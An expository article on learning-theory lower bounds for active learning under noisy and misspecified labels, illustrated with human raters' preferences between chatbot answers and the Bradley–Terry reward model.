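# Lower bounds for active learning with noisy labels, and what they imply for learning from human raters

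## What is active learning, and what can be wrong with a label?

In active learning, a machine learning algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. A label is the answer that the algorithm should learn to give, such as "spam" for an email, "malignant" for a scan, or "the second one is better" for a pair of chatbot answers. Unlabelled examples are usually cheap, but labels are usually expensive because a person has to supply them. For example, labelling the roughly 15 million pictures in the ImageNet collection took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years (Zhu 2023, *Interactive Machine Learning*). An algorithm that requested only the most informative labels could need far fewer of them, and for some problems the reduction is exponential. Much of the theory of active learning is about when that reduction is achievable. Its best-known negative results are lower bounds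 on the number of labels needed when some labels are wrong, as they are when people compare chatbot answers.

In binary classification, examples come from some fixed distribution, and each has one of two labels, $+1$ or $-1$. A classifier is a rule $h$ that assigns a label to every example $x$. Its error rate is the probability that it disagrees with the label of a new random example. The learner picks its rule from a set fixed in advance, called the hypothesis class, such as all straight lines that divide a plane in two. The class may not contain a perfect rule, so the learner is judged by its excess error, which is the error rate of its rule minus that of the best rule in the class. The usual goal is an excess error of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

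How many labels this takes depends on how rich the class is, and the standard measure of richness is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can produce every pattern of labels on them, and the VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set it shatters. Rules of the form "$-1$ below $t$, $+1$ from $t$ upwards" shatter any single point but no two points, because none of them labels the lower point $+1$ and the higher one $-1$, so $d = 1$. Intervals on a line have $d = 2$, and straight lines in the plane have $d = 3$. If every label is correct, a passive learner, which receives the labels of randomly drawn examples, needs a number of labels roughly proportional to $d/\varepsilon$.

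A pool-based active learner starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples. It requests the label of one example, chooses the next based on everything it has seen, and stops when its label budget runs out. Its label complexity is the number of labels it must request to reach a given $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2014) define this as a worst-case quantity, the smallest budget with which some algorithm succeeds on every distribution the assumptions allow. They assume an unlimited supply of unlabelled examples and count only labels.

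### Finding a length threshold

Suppose a rater likes longer answers up to a certain length and shorter ones beyond it. We show the rater two versions of an answer, one slightly longer than the other, and label the pair $+1$ if the rater prefers the shorter version and $-1$ otherwise. Let $x$ be the average length of the two versions, on a scale from 0 for the shortest answers to 1 for the longest. Every label is $-1$ when $x$ is below the rater's ideal length $\theta$, and $+1$ when $x$ is above it. The learner has to find $\theta$, and its hypothesis class consists of all thresholds $t$ on the scale. If the pairs are spread evenly along the scale, a rule with threshold $t$ mislabels a fraction $|t-\theta|$ of them, so an excess error of 0.001 means finding the ideal length to within 0.001 of the range.

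An active learner can do this by binary search. Suppose the ideal length $\theta$ is 0.637. The learner asks about a pair at 0.5, and the rater prefers the longer version, so $\theta$ lies above 0.5. The rater then prefers the shorter version at 0.75, the longer at 0.625, and the shorter at 0.6875. Each answer halves the interval in which $\theta$ can lie. After ten answers that interval is 1/1024 of the range, just under 0.001, and another ten would bring it under a millionth.

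When the pairs to label are chosen at random, most of the labels are wasted. Only the two labelled pairs closest to $\theta$, one on each side, narrow down where it is, and the gap between them shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of labels. A learner that guesses the middle of the gap lands within 0.001 of the ideal length about 86% of the time with 1,000 labels, and needs about 1,500 to do so 95% of the time. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) gives the general form, in which passive learning of a threshold takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels and binary search takes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, a difference known as an "exponential saving".

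The learner saves queries by inferring labels. When the rater prefers the longer version at 0.5, the learner can infer the labels of all pairs below 0.5. This depends on the hypothesis class, and in many classes the label of one example does not determine the labels of many others.

### Classes that give no saving even without errors

Suppose the rater now judges single answers and accepts one only if its length is between $a$ and $b$. The hypothesis class is the set of intervals, which is hardly more complicated than thresholds. But if the band is only 0.001 wide and could be anywhere, we can divide the scale into 1,000 slots of that width, and each rejection rules out only one slot. The learner has to try about 500 slots to find the band with probability one half. Labeling answers at random would take about 700 labels to reach the same probability, so active learning saves much less here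 than it does for thresholds.

*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) describes such cases as a star. The rule "reject everything" is at the centre, and at the end of each spoke is a rule that differs from it in only one slot. Each question rules out at most one spoke, so a star with $N$ spokes can take $N$ questions.

Hanneke and Yang defined the star number $\mathfrak{s}$ of a class as the largest $s$ for which there are examples $x_1, \dots, x_s$ and rules $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_s$ in the class such that each $h_i$ disagrees with $h_0$ on $x_i$ and on none of the other listed examples. If there is no largest $s$, the star number is infinite. For thresholds it is 2. If one point lies on each side of the threshold of $h_0$, moving the threshold down past the lower point flips only that point's label, and moving it up past the upper point flips only the upper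 one's. A third point would share a side with one of these, and any threshold that flips the farther of two points on the same side also flips the nearer one. For intervals the star number is infinite, because a narrow enough interval can contain any one point of a finite collection and none of the others.

For a class with infinitely many rules and labels that are never wrong, Hanneke and Yang proved that the label complexity $\Lambda$ satisfies, up to constant factors,

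$$\max\left\{\min\left\{\mathfrak{s}, \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right\},\; d,\; \log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right\} \;\lesssim\; \Lambda \;\lesssim\; \min\left\{\mathfrak{s}, \tfrac{d}{\varepsilon}\right\}\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the star number is finite, the right-hand side grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, so the exponential saving is achievable. If it is infinite, the left-hand side is at least $1/\varepsilon$, and no strategy for choosing examples from a pool can do exponentially better in the worst case than labeling randomly chosen examples.

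Linear classifiers fall on the wrong side of this line as soon as there are two features. Dasgupta's argument places all the examples on a circle. A straight line can slice off any short arc and leave the rest of the circle on its other side. Take the rule that labels the whole circle $+1$ as the centre of the star, and let each spoke be a line that cuts off one arc containing a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples. There are $1/\varepsilon$ such arcs, they do not overlap, and a question about one of them leaves the learner ignorant of the others. This is the interval problem bent round a curve. (A learner that may compose questions outside the pool escapes it for straight lines, though not for intervals.)

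The bound is for the worst combination of rule and distribution, and many actual problems are easier. If the rater's band covers a fifth of the scale, random questions hit it after about five tries, and two binary searches of about ten questions each then find its ends. Prior knowledge of the band's minimum width also helps. For intervals at least $w$ wide, Hanneke and Yang put the star number between about $2/w$ and $2/w + 2$, so knowing that the band covers at least a tenth of the scale lowers the star number from infinity to between 20 and 22.

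In *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning* (2008), Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman objected more sharply that the classical bounds count the labels a learner needs both to find a good rule and to prove that it is good. If a rater rejects everything, a learner that always outputs the smallest interval consistent with the acceptances so far has the right rule before it asks for any labels, but it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels to confirm this. If the learner does not have to confirm its rule, the exponential rate returns for intervals, with a constant that depends on the width of the true band, but it does not return for every problem. In *Universal Rates for Active Learning* (2024), Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues let the constants depend on the distribution and found that intervals have an exponential rate, while linear classifiers in general can do better than $1/n$ after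 $n$ labels, but only barely on some distributions.

So the worst-case bound suits someone who must fix a labelling budget in advance or certify the result, but it is too pessimistic for someone who only wants the rule to be good in the end. Some of the lower bounds for noisy labels are worst-case bounds of the same type, so the same caution applies to them.

### Four ways a label can fail the learner

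The theory classifies raters' mistakes by how much structure they have, mainly using two quantities. The flip rate $\eta(x)$ is the probability that a single answer about example $x$ is the opposite of the correct one. The noise rate $\nu$ is the share of labels that even the best rule in the class gets wrong.

Bounded noise, also called Massart noise, is the mildest case. The correct rule belongs to the hypothesis class, and every flip rate stays below one half by a fixed margin, so $\eta(x) \le \beta$ for some $\beta < 1/2$. In the length example, this describes a rater who clicks on the wrong version one time in ten at any length, even as close to the ideal as $\theta - 0.001$. If the errors are independent, the learner can ask each question five times and take the majority answer, which is wrong less than one time in a hundred. The search then takes fifty questions instead of ten, still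 far fewer than 1,000.

Under Tsybakov noise, named after the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov, the correct rule is again in the class, and flip rates can be arbitrarily close to one half, but only on a limited share of examples. Formally, the share of examples whose flip rate lies within $\gamma$ of one half is at most a constant times $\gamma^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A rater with an ideal length is a natural example, because a few words more or less hardly matter near that length. If the ideal length $\theta$ is 0.5 and the chance of preferring the shorter version is $1/2 + (x - \theta)$, the flip rate is 40% at a distance of 0.1 from the ideal length and 49.9% at a distance of 0.001. The pairs with a flip rate above 45% make up only a tenth of the scale.

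Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* (2008), studied this one-dimensional case, with a parameter $\kappa$ for the shape of the crossing. They assume that the probability of the label $+1$ differs from one half by an amount of order $|x-\theta|^{\kappa-1}$ near the threshold. With $\kappa = 1$ the probability jumps across one half, which is bounded noise. With $\kappa = 2$ it crosses in a straight line, as in the example just given. With larger $\kappa$ it is flat around the threshold, so the learner gets almost no information from labels over a wide range of examples. (In Tsybakov's notation $\kappa = 1/\alpha$.) Castro and Nowak consider $\kappa = 2$ perhaps the most likely case in practice, because any random error in measuring the features smooths a jump into a slope.

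The agnostic setting drops all these assumptions and allows arbitrary noise. It assumes only that some rule in the class has an error rate of at most $\nu$, and the wrong labels may fall anywhere, including where they do the most damage. Suppose that the ideal length is 0.7, and that a fault in the labelling software swaps the two versions for all pairs between 0.48 and 0.53, so that 5% of the labels are wrong. A binary search first queries the pair at 0.5, records that the rater prefers the shorter version, and discards the upper half of the scale, where the true threshold lies. It then settles on 0.48. That rule disagrees with 17% of the labels, against 5% for the best threshold, so the excess error is 12 percentage points. Repeating the questions would not have helped, because the fault affects the same pairs every time. Noise of this kind takes away the exponential saving, although Hanneke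 (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* that every class keeps some benefit from active learning.

Misspecification means that the rule behind the labels is not in the learner's class, which can happen even when the rater makes no mistakes. Say that 70% of the questions put to a chatbot are factual and 30% are about programming, and that the rater's ideal length is 0.3 for factual questions and 0.6 for programming questions. The rater applies this rule perfectly, so every flip rate is zero. If the learner's class contains only rules with a single length threshold, the best it can do is $t = 0.3$. That rule gets the programming pairs between 0.3 and 0.6 wrong. These are 9% of all pairs, so the noise rate is 9%.

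Differences between people have the same effect when a learner fits one threshold to everybody. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people reward in AI responses, 7% of participants asked at least once for a shorter or more concise response, and 24% asked for a longer or more detailed one. Participants whose other conversations leaned towards requests for shorter responses gave length less weight in their ratings. This pattern is more consistent with lasting differences in taste than with momentary carelessness.

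Misspecification is mathematically a special case of the agnostic setting. From the labels alone, a learner cannot distinguish some answers being swapped by the software from a rater whose taste is too complicated for the learner's class. In practice, the remedy for swapped answers is better data collection, but modeling a rater with two ideal lengths requires a richer class that can take the topic into account.

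### From a preference to a label

Chatbot developers collect human judgements in the same form as the length example. Each example is a prompt with a pair of answers, and the label is the answer that the rater prefers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) discusses a pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. When asked for the name of the South African president, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was more up to date and also much longer. The label does not record which of these differences mattered to the rater.

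The usual assumption about how such labels arise is the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a reward, an unobserved number $r$ for its quality, and the rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to every reward changes none of the probabilities, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level. Nobody derived the model from how people actually read two answers, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a useful approximation that often works well.

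To train a reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that gives each answer a single score, and adjust the parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under this formula. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour.

If all that matters is which of two answers is better, learning a reward is binary classification again. Zhao and Jun (2026) set the problem up this way in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They describe each pair by a vector of features $z$, assume that the difference in reward is a weighted sum $z^{\top}\theta^*$ of those features, and ask the learner for the sign of that sum on every pair. These classifiers are linear and always pass through the origin, but the star on the circle is still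 possible once there are three features. Dasgupta showed this by giving every point on his circle the same third coordinate, which preserves the bad cases. A linear reward therefore does not, in general, guarantee an exponential reduction in the number of labels, even if the raters never err.

Zhao and Jun also assume that the rewards of every pair in their set differ by at least some $\Delta > 0$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this keeps every flip rate at or below $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$, which is bounded noise. The bound gets weaker as $\Delta$ shrinks, and at $\Delta = 0.01$ it allows a flip rate of 49.75%.

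Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the kind of noise depends on the shape of the reward. For the rater with an ideal length $\theta$, the reward of an answer of length $\ell$ might fall with the square of its distance from the ideal, $r(\ell) = -k(\ell - \theta)^2$. If the two versions in a pair differ in length by $h$ and the midpoint of their lengths is $x$, the shorter one then has an advantage of $2kh(x - \theta)$. This advantage is linear in $x$ and is zero at $\theta$, so the probability of preferring the shorter version is nearly linear where it crosses one half, which gives Tsybakov noise with $\kappa = 2$. If the reward instead has a sharp peak, $r(\ell) = -k|\ell - \theta|$, the better version leads by $kh$ in every pair that lies wholly on one side of the ideal length, so the noise is bounded except in an interval of width $h$ around $\theta$.

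The difference is large for binary search. With the smooth reward and $2kh = 10$, the rater answers correctly 73% of the time at a distance of 0.1 from the ideal length. But if the earlier answers were right, every pair in the search from the seventh question on lies within 0.008 of $\theta$, where the rater is right at most 52% of the time.

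## Why does arbitrary noise remove the exponential saving?

Near the end of the binary search with the smooth reward, a single answer provides almost no information, so the learner must ask many raters each question and take the majority answer. Five answers were enough at a flip rate of 10%, but at 48% it takes about 1,700 to make the majority right 95% of the time, and at 49% it takes about 6,800. Each time the flip rate's distance from 50% halves, the number of answers needed quadruples. The lower bounds for arbitrary noise come from problems in which the learner cannot avoid a question with a flip rate close to 50%.

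### A biased coin

Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-realizable Case*, proved the lower bound that later work builds on. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, give its simplest form, which uses only one example. We can think of the example as one prompt with one pair of answers, which the learner may show to as many raters as it likes. In a pool, the example appears repeatedly, each time with a fresh label. The label is $+1$ with probability either $1/2+\varepsilon$ or $1/2-\varepsilon$, and the learner does not know which. The hypothesis class has two rules, "always $+1$" and "always $-1$". One has an error rate of $1/2-\varepsilon$ and the other $1/2+\varepsilon$, so the wrong choice has an excess error of $2\varepsilon$. To keep the excess error below $\varepsilon$, the learner has to find out which label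 is more likely.

Taking the majority is one way to find out, and a short calculation shows that no other way is much better. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of one answer when the probability of $+1$ is $1/2+\gamma$, and $P_-$ its distribution when the probability is $1/2-\gamma$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is the average amount of evidence that one answer provides for $P_+$ over $P_-$ when $P_+$ is true, with evidence measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

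$$\mathrm{KL}(P_+\,\|\,P_-)=\left(\tfrac12+\gamma\right)\ln\frac{\frac12+\gamma}{\frac12-\gamma}+\left(\tfrac12-\gamma\right)\ln\frac{\frac12-\gamma}{\frac12+\gamma}=2\gamma\,\ln\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}\approx 8\gamma^2.$$

The square appears because the average evidence per answer is the product of two factors, each proportional to $\gamma$. An answer of $+1$ is evidence for $P_+$ of size about $4\gamma$, and an answer of $-1$ is equally strong evidence against it. The probability of a $+1$ exceeds that of a $-1$ by only $2\gamma$, so most of this evidence cancels, leaving an average of about $4\gamma \times 2\gamma = 8\gamma^2$.

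Evidence from independent answers adds up, so $n$ answers provide about $8\gamma^2 n$. A standard result, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, turns this into a limit on every decision procedure. A procedure can make two errors here, deciding for $P_-$ when $P_+$ is true and the reverse, and the probabilities of these errors always add up to at least $\frac12 e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the divergence between the two distributions of everything the learner sees. If both probabilities are to be at most $\delta$, then $2\delta \ge \frac12 e^{-8\gamma^2 n}$, which gives

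$$n \;\gtrsim\; \frac{1}{8\gamma^2}\ln\frac{1}{4\delta}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 2,000 answers, while the majority vote uses 6,800. A better procedure might need only about a third as many answers as the majority vote, but the number would still grow as $1/\gamma^2$.

Having a whole pool to choose from does not help an active learner if the labels of the other examples have the same distribution whichever way the coin leans. Answers about those examples then give no evidence about the coin. The learner can use earlier answers to choose each question, but it follows the same rule in both cases, so its choices add no evidence beyond those answers. The total divergence is therefore about $8\gamma^2$ times the expected number of questions about the uncertain example. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) describes Kääriäinen's argument as a reduction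 of active learning to estimating a mean. Binary search is fast because one answer determines the labels of many other examples, but here no other label gives information about the one the learner needs.

### From a coin to a noise rate

In the coin problem, even the better rule gets almost half of the labels wrong. To get a bound for a lower noise rate $\nu$, we can add an easy example $x_0$, which has probability $1-p$ and always has the label $+1$. The uncertain example $x_1$ has probability $p$, and its label is $+1$ with probability $1/2+\gamma$ or $1/2-\gamma$. The best rule errs only on $x_1$, at a rate of $p(1/2-\gamma)$, and predicting the less likely label for $x_1$ raises the error rate by $2\gamma p$. We set the best rule's error rate to $\nu$ and the increase to just over $\varepsilon$, which gives $p \approx 2\nu+\varepsilon$ and $\gamma \approx \varepsilon/(2p)$. For small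 $\varepsilon$, $p$ is about $2\nu$ and the bias $\gamma$ is about $\varepsilon/(4\nu)$.

An active learner can request all of its labels at $x_1$, and it needs on the order of $1/\gamma^2$, or $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$, of them. A passive learner gets a label at $x_1$ only a fraction $p$ of the time. The rest of its labels are for $x_0$, whose correct label is already known, so it needs $1/p$ times as many labels in total, or on the order of $\nu/\varepsilon^2$.

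If $\nu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, then $x_1$ has a probability of 21%, and raters split on it by 52.4% to 47.6%. With a majority vote, an active learner needs about 1,200 labels to be right 95% of the time, and a passive learner needs about 5,700. The active learner saves a factor of roughly $1/(2\nu)$, however small $\varepsilon$ becomes. Without noise, the advantage of binary search over random labels grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

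This problem already arises with length thresholds. Suppose 79% of the pairs are so long that every rater prefers the shorter version, and the other 21% all lie at 0.5, where raters are nearly evenly split. The thresholds 0.4 and 0.6 agree on the very long pairs and disagree at 0.5. Binary search doesn't help here, because the learner knows from the start which question matters and has to ask it over a thousand times. Kääriäinen proved that the same thing can happen in any hypothesis class. For every $\nu > \varepsilon > 0$ there is a distribution with noise rate $\nu$ on which an active learner needs on the order of $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels to succeed with probability above one half.

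The exponential saving can disappear even when no one corrupts the labels on purpose. In this example, the best threshold gives the majority answer on every pair, and the raters' errors are independent. Hanneke and Yang proved the $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ bound even for what they call benign noise, where the noise rate is at most $\nu$ and the class contains the rule that always gives the more likely label. For the saving to disappear, it is enough that the bias of the coin may shrink along with $\varepsilon$. Bounded noise fixes a minimum bias in advance, so the saving remains.

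### Many uncertain examples at once

A richer class can contain many such coins, and the learner then has to work out each one separately. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, used this to strengthen the bound to the order of

$$\frac{d\,\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension. Their theorem requires $1 < d < \infty$ and $2\varepsilon \le \nu \le 1/4$, and it applies to any learner that succeeds with probability at least one half.

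The proof starts from $d$ examples that the class shatters. One of them, $x_0$, always has the label $+1$. The other $d-1$ equally share a total probability of $p = 2(\nu+2\varepsilon)$, which the condition on $\nu$ and $\varepsilon$ keeps from exceeding 1. Each of these has a more likely label, which appears with probability $1/2+\gamma$, where $\gamma = \varepsilon/(\nu+2\varepsilon)$. A separate fair coin flip decides whether that label is $+1$ or $-1$. Because the class shatters the examples, it has a rule for every pattern of likely labels, and what the learner finds out about one example doesn't help with the others. The best rule predicts the more likely label for every example and has an error rate of $p(1/2-\gamma) = \nu$.

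A wrong guess about one uncertain example adds $2\gamma p/(d-1)$ to the error rate. If the learner gets a quarter of the uncertain examples wrong, the excess error is $\gamma p/2$, which equals $\varepsilon$. So the learner has to get more than three quarters of them right.

Suppose the learner has a budget of $c(d-1)/\gamma^2$ questions, for a small constant $c$. However it divides them, at most a quarter of the uncertain examples can receive $4c/\gamma^2$ questions or more. Each of the others gets too few answers for the learner to tell reliably which way it leans. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that with $c = 1/125$ the learner guesses wrong on each of these with probability at least one third. One third of three quarters is one quarter, so on average the learner makes just enough mistakes to fail. Comparing the binomial distribution with the normal then shows that it fails at least half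 the time.

This failure rate is an average over all patterns of leans, so every learner has some pattern on which it fails at least that often. That pattern depends on the learner, so the proof shows only that no learner can do well on all of the patterns. Read literally, the theorem makes a stronger claim, that a single distribution defeats every learner. This cannot be right, because a learner that always outputs the best rule for that distribution would succeed on it without requesting any labels.

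For $d = 100$ and $\nu = 0.1$, with every constant set to one, the formulas give these label counts. The favourable class in the first row has a star number close to $d$.

| Setting | Order of growth | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.005$ | $\varepsilon = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, no noise, favourable class | $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | 460 | 530 | 690 |
| Passive, no noise | $d/\varepsilon$ | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
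| Active, 10% noise | $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 10,000 | 40,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Passive, 10% noise | $d\nu/\varepsilon^2$ | 100,000 | 400,000 | 10,000,000 |

Halving $\varepsilon$ adds about 70 labels in the first row, doubles the number of labels in the second, and quadruples it in the last two. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an active learner with 10% noise needs about as many labels as a passive learner with perfect labels, and for smaller $\varepsilon$ it needs more. Its advantage over a passive learner with the same noise stays at a factor of ten ($1/\nu$). Beygelzimer and colleagues trace this factor to the easy example $x_0$. The same construction gives the classical lower bound for passive learning, and the active learner does better only because it can stop requesting labels for $x_0$ once the answer is obvious.

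The table shows how the number of labels grows, not how many to plan for. With the constant from the proof, the theorem shows only that about 114 labels are too few for $d = 100$, $\nu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Raters then split 58 to 42 on each of the 99 uncertain examples. Collecting 17 labels for each of these examples and taking the majority gives roughly even odds of success and uses about 1,700 labels. The number needed for even odds on this family of distributions is therefore between 114 and about 1,700, well short of 10,000.

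The lower bound can also be expressed as a fraction of the labels a passive learner uses. Beygelzimer and colleagues use this form to explain why the same term kept appearing in analyses of active learning algorithms. Suppose a passive learner reaches a certain accuracy after $T$ labelled examples. Its excess error is then about $\sqrt{d\nu/T}$, and substituting this into the lower bound gives $\nu T$. To get the same guarantee from the same stream of examples, an active learner must still request about a fraction $\nu$ of the labels, so with 10% noise it can skip at most about nine in ten.

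Hanneke and Yang later proved a version with wider conditions. It covers classes with $d = 1$, such as thresholds, and every noise rate below one half, provided that $\varepsilon < (1-2\nu)/24$ and $\delta \le 1/24$. Up to constants, their lower bound for arbitrary noise is

$$\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(d+\log\frac1\delta\right)+\min\left\{\mathfrak{s},\frac1\varepsilon\right\}.$$

The second term counts the labels that a large star number requires even without noise. The $\log(1/\delta)$ comes from the coins and reflects the extra labels needed for higher confidence. Without noise, the optimal number of labels hardly depends on $\delta$ in the range considered, because enough correct labels settle the answer with certainty.

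### Consistent labels do not help if the class is wrong

Kääriäinen's other lower bound uses labels with no randomness. In place of the single uncertain example, there are a million different prompts, each with a longer and a shorter answer. The rater always gives the same preference when asked about the same prompt. For reasons that depend on the content, the rater prefers the longer answer on 51% of the prompts and the shorter one on 49%. The learner's class has only two rules, "the longer answer is better" and "the shorter answer is better".

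The better of these rules is wrong on 49% of the prompts and the other on 51%. Telling them apart is the same problem as finding the leader of a 51–49 race with an opinion poll. Even if every voter is sure whom to vote for, a pollster needs about 6,800 interviews to identify the leader with 95% confidence. Interviewing the same voter twice adds no information, so the usual remedy for noise, repeating the question, doesn't help here.

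To turn this into a proof, we fix the label of each prompt in advance by flipping a slightly biased coin. Each new question then reveals one flip, and the KL divergence calculation works as before. The number of prompts has to be large because with only a few, the actual share of $+1$ labels could differ noticeably from the coin's bias. The learner could also memorise the answers to a large fraction of the prompts and do well without knowing which rule is better.

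As Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy restate it, Kääriäinen's theorem applies to any class with two rules that agree on one example and disagree on infinitely many. If the number of labels an active learner uses has a limit that depends only on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, then the learner needs on the order of $(\nu^2/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$ labels on some distribution whose labels are perfectly consistent but generated by a rule outside the class. Like $x_0$ above, the example on which the two rules agree is there to bring the noise rate down to $\nu$.

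Thresholds meet the condition, since thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 agree at a length of 1 and disagree at every length between 0.4 and 0.6. The learner can therefore lose its exponential saving even when the rater is perfectly consistent, if the rater's taste does not follow a threshold.

A richer class lowers the noise rate $\nu$ but usually raises the VC dimension $d$. Halving $\nu$ lowers the bound $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ as long as $d$ grows less than fourfold. One extra threshold is enough to fit the rater with two ideal lengths, but fitting the rater with a million unrelated preferences would require a VC dimension of a million, so the larger class would not help.

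### When two rules differ on only a few examples

The polling argument fails when the two rules disagree on only a few prompts. If they differ on only 500, the learner can ask about all 500 and then knows which rule is better, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The argument therefore depends on the diameter of the class, which is the largest number of examples on which any two of its rules disagree. Ben-David and Urner (2014) studied this situation for passive learning in *The sample complexity of agnostic learning under deterministic labels*. They found that when the labels are consistent, some classes of VC dimension $d$ can be learned from about $d/\varepsilon$ random examples, while others with the same VC dimension need on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$.

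In some of the easier classes, a learner can reach the lower figure only if it is allowed to output a rule from outside the class, for instance by memorising the labels it has seen. A learner that must pick a rule from the class still needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the diameter matters for passive learning. If the diameter is infinite, consistent labels do not improve on the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$. If it is a finite number $K$, the 2014 work showed that about $K/\varepsilon$ examples are enough, and the new bound reduces this to about $K^{1/3}/\varepsilon$ for a fixed VC dimension $d$ and confidence. For general $d$, the leading term is $K^{1/3}d^{2/3}/\varepsilon$, which is the best possible for some classes, up to logarithmic factors.

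The unusual exponent comes from a trade-off between two ways of learning. Suppose two rules differ on $K$ equally likely examples with total probability $q$. A passive learner can estimate which rule is better. An excess error of $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a bias of $\varepsilon/(2q)$ among these examples, so estimation takes on the order of $q^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels from the disputed region, or $q/\varepsilon^2$ random labels altogether. The learner can instead memorise the labels it sees. After $n$ random labels, it has seen about $nq$ of the $K$ disputed examples, and either rule would have been wrong on about half of those. Memorising them therefore lowers the error rate by about $nq^2/(2K)$, which reaches $\varepsilon$ when $n$ is on the order of $K\varepsilon/q^2$. As $q$ grows, estimation needs more labels and memorisation needs fewer. The hardest case is where they need the same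 number, at $q \approx K^{1/3}\varepsilon$, and that number is about $K^{1/3}/\varepsilon$.

With $K = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is about 10,000 random labels, compared with a million for an infinite diameter, ignoring constants. An active learner that chooses between two rules never needs more than $K$ labels, so here it needs at most 1,000, however small $\varepsilon$ is. But a finite diameter no longer reduces the number of labels needed for passive learning once $K$ reaches $1/\varepsilon^3$, which is a million examples when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Ben-David and colleagues leave active learning for classes with more than two rules to future work.

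Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy had already studied the case where the correct rule may lie outside the class but every flip rate stays below one half by a fixed margin, which includes perfectly consistent labels. They showed that an exponential saving is possible for every such distribution if and only if the star number and the diameter are both finite. Thresholds have a star number of 2 but an infinite diameter. The rules that accept exactly one item from an infinite list have a finite diameter, since any two of them differ on only two items, but their star number is infinite. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy doubt that any interesting class satisfies both conditions. In practice, then, a consistent rater is not enough for the exponential saving, and the learner's class also has to contain the correct rule.

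### How far the bound reaches

Kääriäinen concluded that "exponential savings should not be expected in realistic models of active learning". He also doubted that bounded noise was more realistic than no noise. His conclusion is fair for learners that aim for very high accuracy but too pessimistic for others.

The noise term $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ is small unless $\varepsilon$ is well below $\nu$. With a noise rate of 10%, it overtakes the noiseless term $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ at an excess error of about 0.06. By these formulas, a learner with $d = 100$ can reach a total error rate of 16% with a few hundred labels, but going from there to 11% multiplies the noise term by 36. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) reports that the first general algorithm for arbitrary noise, called $A^2$, came with proofs of an exponential saving in this low-accuracy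 regime for thresholds, and for linear classifiers through the origin when the examples are spread evenly over a sphere.

A more general guarantee exists for learners that are content with a total error rate of some constant multiple of $\nu$. According to *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023), if any algorithm can achieve this with $m^*$ labels, theirs can do it with on the order of $m^*\log|H|$, where $|H|$ is the number of rules in the class. So if a problem is easy for active learning at that level of accuracy, noise does not make it hopeless. (The extra factor is unavoidable in general for an efficient algorithm, since doing better is NP-hard.)

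The quadratic dependence on $\nu$ also means that reducing label noise helps an active learner proportionally more than a passive one. If more careful raters lower the noise rate from 10% to 5%, the active figure for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ falls from 10,000 to 2,500, while the passive figure falls from 100,000 to 50,000.

The bound is also a worst case over distributions chosen according to $\varepsilon$. For higher target accuracy, the proof uses coins that are closer to fair, whereas a real collection of prompts stays the same. If raters split 52.4 to 47.6 on some pair, about 1,200 answers identify the majority preference with 95% confidence and about 2,400 with 99%, whatever the accuracy target. A stricter target can, however, force the learner to deal with other pairs, on which the raters are even closer to an even split. If there are few of those, the learner can get them wrong with little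 effect on its overall accuracy, and the number of labels may grow much more slowly than $1/\varepsilon^2$.

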